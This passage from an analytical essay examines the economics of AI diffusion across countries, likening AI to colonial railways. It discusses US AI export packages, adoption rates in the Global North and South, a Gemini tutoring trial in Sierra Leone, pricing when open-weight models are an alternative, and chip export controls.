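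Each package had to cover hardware, data, models, security and applications (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). American diplomats will offer foreign governments a menu of these packages. The chosen groups also get faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering every layer.

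A country that buys a whole package may find it hard to replace one part later, such as by switching to a local company's application. This is an inference, and the difficulty will depend on the package. Salesforce's package, for example, runs other companies' models as well as its own.

### Who uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 17.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 worldwide used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, in the first quarter of 2026. The share was 27.5 percent in the richer countries of the "Global North" and 15.4 percent in the poorer "Global South". In the second quarter these figures rose to 18.8, 28.8 and 16.2 percent, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

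The gap in AI use between the North and the South is widening, as Microsoft stresses, but only in percentage points. The ratio has hardly changed, because use has been growing at a similar rate in both. People in the North were about 1.75 times as likely to use AI as people in the South in the first half of 2025, and about 1.78 times as likely a year later.

Some of the gap comes from internet access, which 90 percent of people have in the North and 66 percent in the South. Dividing use by access suggests that about 31 percent of people online in the North use AI, against 23 percent in the South, so better connections would probably close only part of the gap. Microsoft's method somewhat exaggerates the link between access and use, because it already adjusts the estimates for internet access. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* also links lower AI use in poorer countries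 to weak electricity supply, skills, management and institutions.

The estimates come from data that Microsoft collects through its own products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices. They are presumably less reliable where most people go online by phone. They also count someone who asked one question the same as someone who uses AI all day, so they are weak evidence of how much anyone gains.

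A country's gains from AI also depend partly on how well the models work in its language. In Japan the share of people using AI rose by a third between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, which Microsoft links to models becoming much better at Japanese. On a standard test of general knowledge, the accuracy of OpenAI's models in Japanese rose from about 50 percent in early 2023 to about 80 percent in 2024, and on a harder test GPT-5 did slightly better in Japanese than in English. Japanese developers uploaded 129 percent more code changes to GitHub than a year earlier, compared with 78 percent worldwide. New government policies took effect in the same period, so better models may not explain all of the growth. The Meiji government had to pay translators to make foreign knowledge readable, but foreign companies now do much of that work in widely spoken languages for their own reasons.

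### A tutoring trial in Sierra Leone

User counts don't measure what people gain from a foreign AI system. *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026) provides one of the few direct measurements from a poor country. It reports a trial in Sierra Leone of a tutoring feature of Google's Gemini model, covering 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use the tutor in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, with two students sharing each device. Teachers planned these lessons and led the class discussions. Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training.

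Students in the classes with the tutor scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the others, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The margin of error is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. The researchers estimate that the gain equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in poorer countries. That figure is so large for eight weeks partly because students there usually learn little in a year.

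An outside firm wrote and scored the tests without knowing which students had used the tutor, and the researchers registered their plan in advance with the AEA RCT Registry. Both precautions reduce the risk of bias, which matters because Google was testing its own product. The registry lists 1,637 students at the final test but only 1,423 with complete data, a group that excludes about a fifth of those enrolled. If weaker students dropped out more often in the classes with the tutor, the gain would look too large.

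The other classes had ordinary lessons without Gemini, so the trial can't separate the tutor's effect from the effects of the devices, the work in pairs or the novelty. That may not matter to schools considering the whole arrangement, but it would matter to a government choosing between Gemini and a cheaper program on the same tablets.

Stronger students gained more, with the effect about 0.2 larger for each standard deviation a student scored above average at the start. By that estimate, a student who started one standard deviation above average gained roughly 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below gained less than 0.1. The researchers suspect that low motivation and weak reading and digital skills held the weaker students back.

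The students keep what they learned, so nobody can send this gain abroad. Sierra Leone's overall gain also depends on what it would have to pay to keep using the tutor.

### What a buyer keeps

A hypothetical Ghanaian insurance company pays staff $100,000 a year to process claims. With the best foreign AI model, it needs only $40,000 of staff time, so the AI is worth $60,000 a year to the company. Serving the company costs the provider $5,000.

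If several providers compete, the price falls close to the cost of supplying the service, say to $6,000, and the company keeps $54,000 of its $60,000 saving. A single provider that knows what the service is worth to the company could charge $55,000 and leave it $5,000. But providers seldom know this, and usually charge all customers the same rates. If a second company would pay at most $40,000, the provider earns more by charging both companies $40,000 than by charging only the first company $60,000, and the first company keeps $20,000.

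Now suppose the insurer could use an open-weight model instead. It makes more mistakes, so it saves $50,000 of staff time, and it costs $10,000 a year to run on rented computers. The insurer would keep $40,000, so it won't buy the better model unless that leaves it at least as much. The most the provider can charge is

$$p_{\max} = (V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{open}}) + c_{\text{open}}$$

where $V_{\text{best}}$ and $V_{\text{open}}$ are what the two models are worth to the buyer before paying for them, and $c_{\text{open}}$ is the cost of running the open one. Here that is $10,000 plus $10,000, or $20,000.

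The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, but the formula depends on how much that lag matters for the task. If the open model processes claims equally well, the limit falls to $10,000. If only the newest closed model can do the work, the open model sets no limit. So open-weight models probably hold prices down for routine office work but do little to hold them down for the hardest research and programming, where being first is worth the most.

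An insurer's savings on staff overstate its country's gain, because the staff lose wages. The table therefore adds up the gains and losses of the insurer and its former staff, who used to earn the $60,000. It assumes that the insurer is locally owned.

| Who sells the AI | Price | Insurer keeps | Country's gain if staff find work at the same pay | At half the pay | If they find no work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
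| Competing providers | $6,000 | $54,000 | $54,000 | $24,000 | −$6,000 |
| One provider, with an open-weight alternative | $20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 |
| One provider, no alternative | $55,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | −$25,000 | −$55,000 |

A country's gains from AI depend about equally on the price it pays and on what happens to the staff whose work AI takes over. A country could pay a fair price and still lose if the people AI replaces stay out of work. It would do better if an insurer, for example, used AI to handle more claims with the same staff.

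Open-weight models limit prices only for buyers who can switch to them. An insurer, for example, needs a technician who can set one up or a company that will run it for a fee. If the insurer would have to spend $15,000 to rebuild its systems, its current provider can charge up to $15,000 more than the open-weight alternative before the insurer leaves.

### The historical conditions applied to AI

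Seven conditions seemed to separate good outcomes from bad ones in the historical cases. Applying them to AI requires inference, though Microsoft's figures and the trial in Sierra Leone give some direct evidence.

Access to AI is mostly open, since anyone with an internet connection and a little money can use it, just as any farmer near a Ghanaian railway station could send cocoa by train. But in the poorer countries, 11 percent of people have no electricity and a third have no internet, so they lack access, as villages far from the railway did.

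The railways helped most where they replaced expensive transport. Qualified teachers are scarce in rural Sierra Leone, so an AI tutor may be worth more there than where teachers are plentiful. The same should hold for medical or legal advice. Market size also matters, as it did for India's railways. A poor country with few offices, insurers and software firms may gain little from cheap AI for office work, however large the saving on each task.

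The gains from AI seem to depend on schooling, more like those from Bosnia's railways than those from Ghana's. Ghana's farmers didn't need to read to sell cocoa, but in Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most from the AI tutor. About 70 percent of people in the richer countries have basic digital skills, compared with 48 percent in the poorer ones. There is less evidence about law enforcement, though companies will presumably hesitate to give an AI system their customers' records where courts can't punish misuse.

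Employers invested in workers when they had trouble keeping them. AI employers mostly don't have this problem, since a data centre needs about a hundred people. Labelling the data that models learn from takes more people, but employers can move that work to another country when wages rise, so they have as little reason to invest in their workers as the Rhodesian copper mining companies had.

Competition among AI providers is strong at present, which favours buyers. AI providers will be harder to regulate than power companies were, because a provider with no staff or equipment in the country can refuse to comply and stop selling there.

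Contracts for AI infrastructure need different terms from those for railways. India's right to buy its railways gave the state track that lasted, but a right to buy a data centre after 25 years would give it a building and worn-out computers. Guaranteed notice before a service ends and a right for the buyer to move its data elsewhere would be more useful.

There is little evidence on whether using AI builds local skills. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that Gemini had taught them new ways to explain familiar topics, which is a small spillover. Students seldom used it just to get answers. A company might instead stop training junior staff because AI does their work, and would lose local skills while its profits rose.

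### Where the comparison fails

People can use an AI model that runs on another continent, whereas the gains from a railway faded within a few dozen kilometres of the track. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Australia, Italy and South Korea among the countries with no large AI cluster that is publicly known and running. Yet about 41 percent of working-age South Koreans used AI in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 33 percent of Americans, whose country hosts most of the computers that run AI. This also makes the gains harder to measure, because researchers can't compare a connected district with an unconnected one next door.

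Chips also don't last nearly as long as railway track. Owners replace them every three to six years, and the investment firm New Street Research, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite, estimates that this depreciation costs about seven times as much a year as electricity. Ghana's railway towns outlasted the trains because people had settled and built there. A data centre has so few permanent staff that it gives people little reason to settle nearby, so its local effects will probably fade faster if the owner leaves. The grid connection and whatever its staff and suppliers had learned would remain.

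**Foreign governments can cut off access to AI**, whereas nobody in London could switch off an Indian railway once India controlled it. For example, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, published in November 2026, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers more likely than most countries to let chips leak elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States don't need a licence if they meet reporting requirements. The rule also restricts chip sales to data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes.

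A Malaysian company now needs American permission to get chips for a data centre in Johor, but Google does not. This rule will probably shift some ownership of hosting from local firms to American ones, though that is an inference and the rule's stated purpose is national security. The rule also makes the short life of chips a weakness for the host country. If Malaysia took over a foreign data centre and the United States then refused to supply new chips, the machines would be out of date within about five years. Vernon's obsolescing bargain therefore applies poorly here. A refusal would also hurt the United States, which would lose sales and give buyers a reason to turn to China.

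**AI may replace what a country exports.** Some countries earn much of their foreign income from call centres, bookkeeping and programming. Railways ruined craftsmen in the places they reached. But a Philippine call centre can lose its customers to AI even if nobody in the Philippines uses it, so avoiding AI would not protect these exports.

The effect on an exporting country's income depends on how much demand grows as prices fall. If AI halves the price of writing software and foreign clients order twice as much, the country earns the same. If they order only 50 percent more, it earns a quarter less. Microsoft points to the number of American software developers, which rose 8.5 percent in 2025 to a record 2.2 million as AI coding tools spread. This shows that demand can grow quickly, but it is weaker evidence for exporters, because a client who can now do the work in-house may hire at home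 and drop the contractor abroad.

### Three positions

Some expect the gains from using AI to spread widely, whoever owns the technology. History gives this view good support. British railways returned much less to their investors than to society, and farmers in India and northern Nigeria gained from railways that outsiders controlled. AI use is growing in almost every country, open-weight models limit what providers can charge, and poor countries can use AI without building anything first. The view is weaker on exports, because cheaper AI does little for someone whose job it replaced, and on prices, which may be low today partly because companies are spending heavily to win customers. Whether prices stay low depends on whether several providers survive.

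Others see a return to colonial dependence. The resemblance is closest in how much foreign governments decide. William Kimmitt, a senior Commerce Department official, said the export programme would help ensure that global AI infrastructure is "built on American technology, standards, and values". Malaysia had no vote on the American licence rule, much as Bosnians had no say when Hungary blocked their railway to Split. The resemblance is weaker on income. Colonial governments could force people to pay for railways they hadn't asked for, and some companies used violence to get workers. A country today can refuse an American package or buy from a Chinese company, and that choice is valuable, especially while the two are competing for customers. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, criticise the programme for nearly the opposite reason, arguing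 that the US government should use it as a tool of economic statecraft, not to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway.

The dependence argument is most convincing about local capability. Outsiders held most of the senior posts on India's railways for about seventy years, even as farm income rose. A country could gain from AI for just as long and still have few people able to build or repair the systems it relies on.

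A third group wants countries to build their own AI. Their best historical example is Japan, and their best current argument is the American licence rule. But building AI is expensive. In March 2024 India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years to give Indian firms and researchers cheap computing and to support Indian models. At roughly $5 billion per 100 megawatts, the whole budget would pay for a data centre of about 25 megawatts. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 megawatts running by December 2025.

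Countries that want their own AI infrastructure face obstacles besides money. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for Europe. A year later no construction had begun. The centres would presumably run mostly on American chips, so even Europe would be only partly independent.

The World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, task-specific "small AI" to local languages and needs, and leave the most advanced models to others. This is closer to how Japan developed its railways than building everything at home would be. Japan bought British locomotives and learned to run its railways long before it could build its own engines in quantity. By inference, the equivalent today would be to buy foreign AI where it is best, train people to run and adapt open-weight models, and build models from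 scratch later if at all. A country that can run an open-weight model also has a fallback if a foreign provider cuts it off, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, though the country would still need chips to run it.

### Forecasts for four kinds of country

These forecasts are inferences from the historical cases and from current ownership. A country can belong to more than one group.

The countries whose companies own the leading AI models, chiefly the United States and China, will receive most of the profits from them. If open-weight models stay within a few months of the best, those profits will be modest compared with what users gain, as British railway companies' profits were. If the gap grows to several years, or open-weight developers stop publishing their models, prices for the hardest work should rise and owners will keep much more of the gains. Comparing the prices of leading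 models with the cost of running open ones would show which is happening.

**Supplier countries**, such as Taiwan, will do well as long as companies keep building data centres. They have an advantage over the British firms that sold locomotives to India, because customers have to replace chips every few years. But if spending on data centres falls sharply, their exports will fall first, while users of existing AI services carry on much as before.

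Host countries will gain mainly from taxes and electricity charges, and only if they don't give both away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a year's delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million over its life, compared with $338 million for losing typical state tax incentives. If this is roughly true elsewhere, a government that can approve and connect a site a year sooner could refuse a tax break and still attract the investor. Hosts that depend on American chips will also have to keep on good terms with Washington. In November 2026 Qatar made an agreement that will let it import tens of billions of dollars' worth of these chips, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Few poorer countries could offer the United States as much in return.

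**User countries** are the largest group, and their results will vary most. Those with reliable electricity, decent schools and several competing providers should gain more from AI than most hosts do from data centres. Countries that rely on exporting office services could also lose income, and for some of them the loss may exceed their gains from AI in the next few years. If most people in poorer countries are online by 2030 but the gap in AI use between richer and poorer countries is still about 1.8 to 1, skills and prices will be more likely causes than missing cables.
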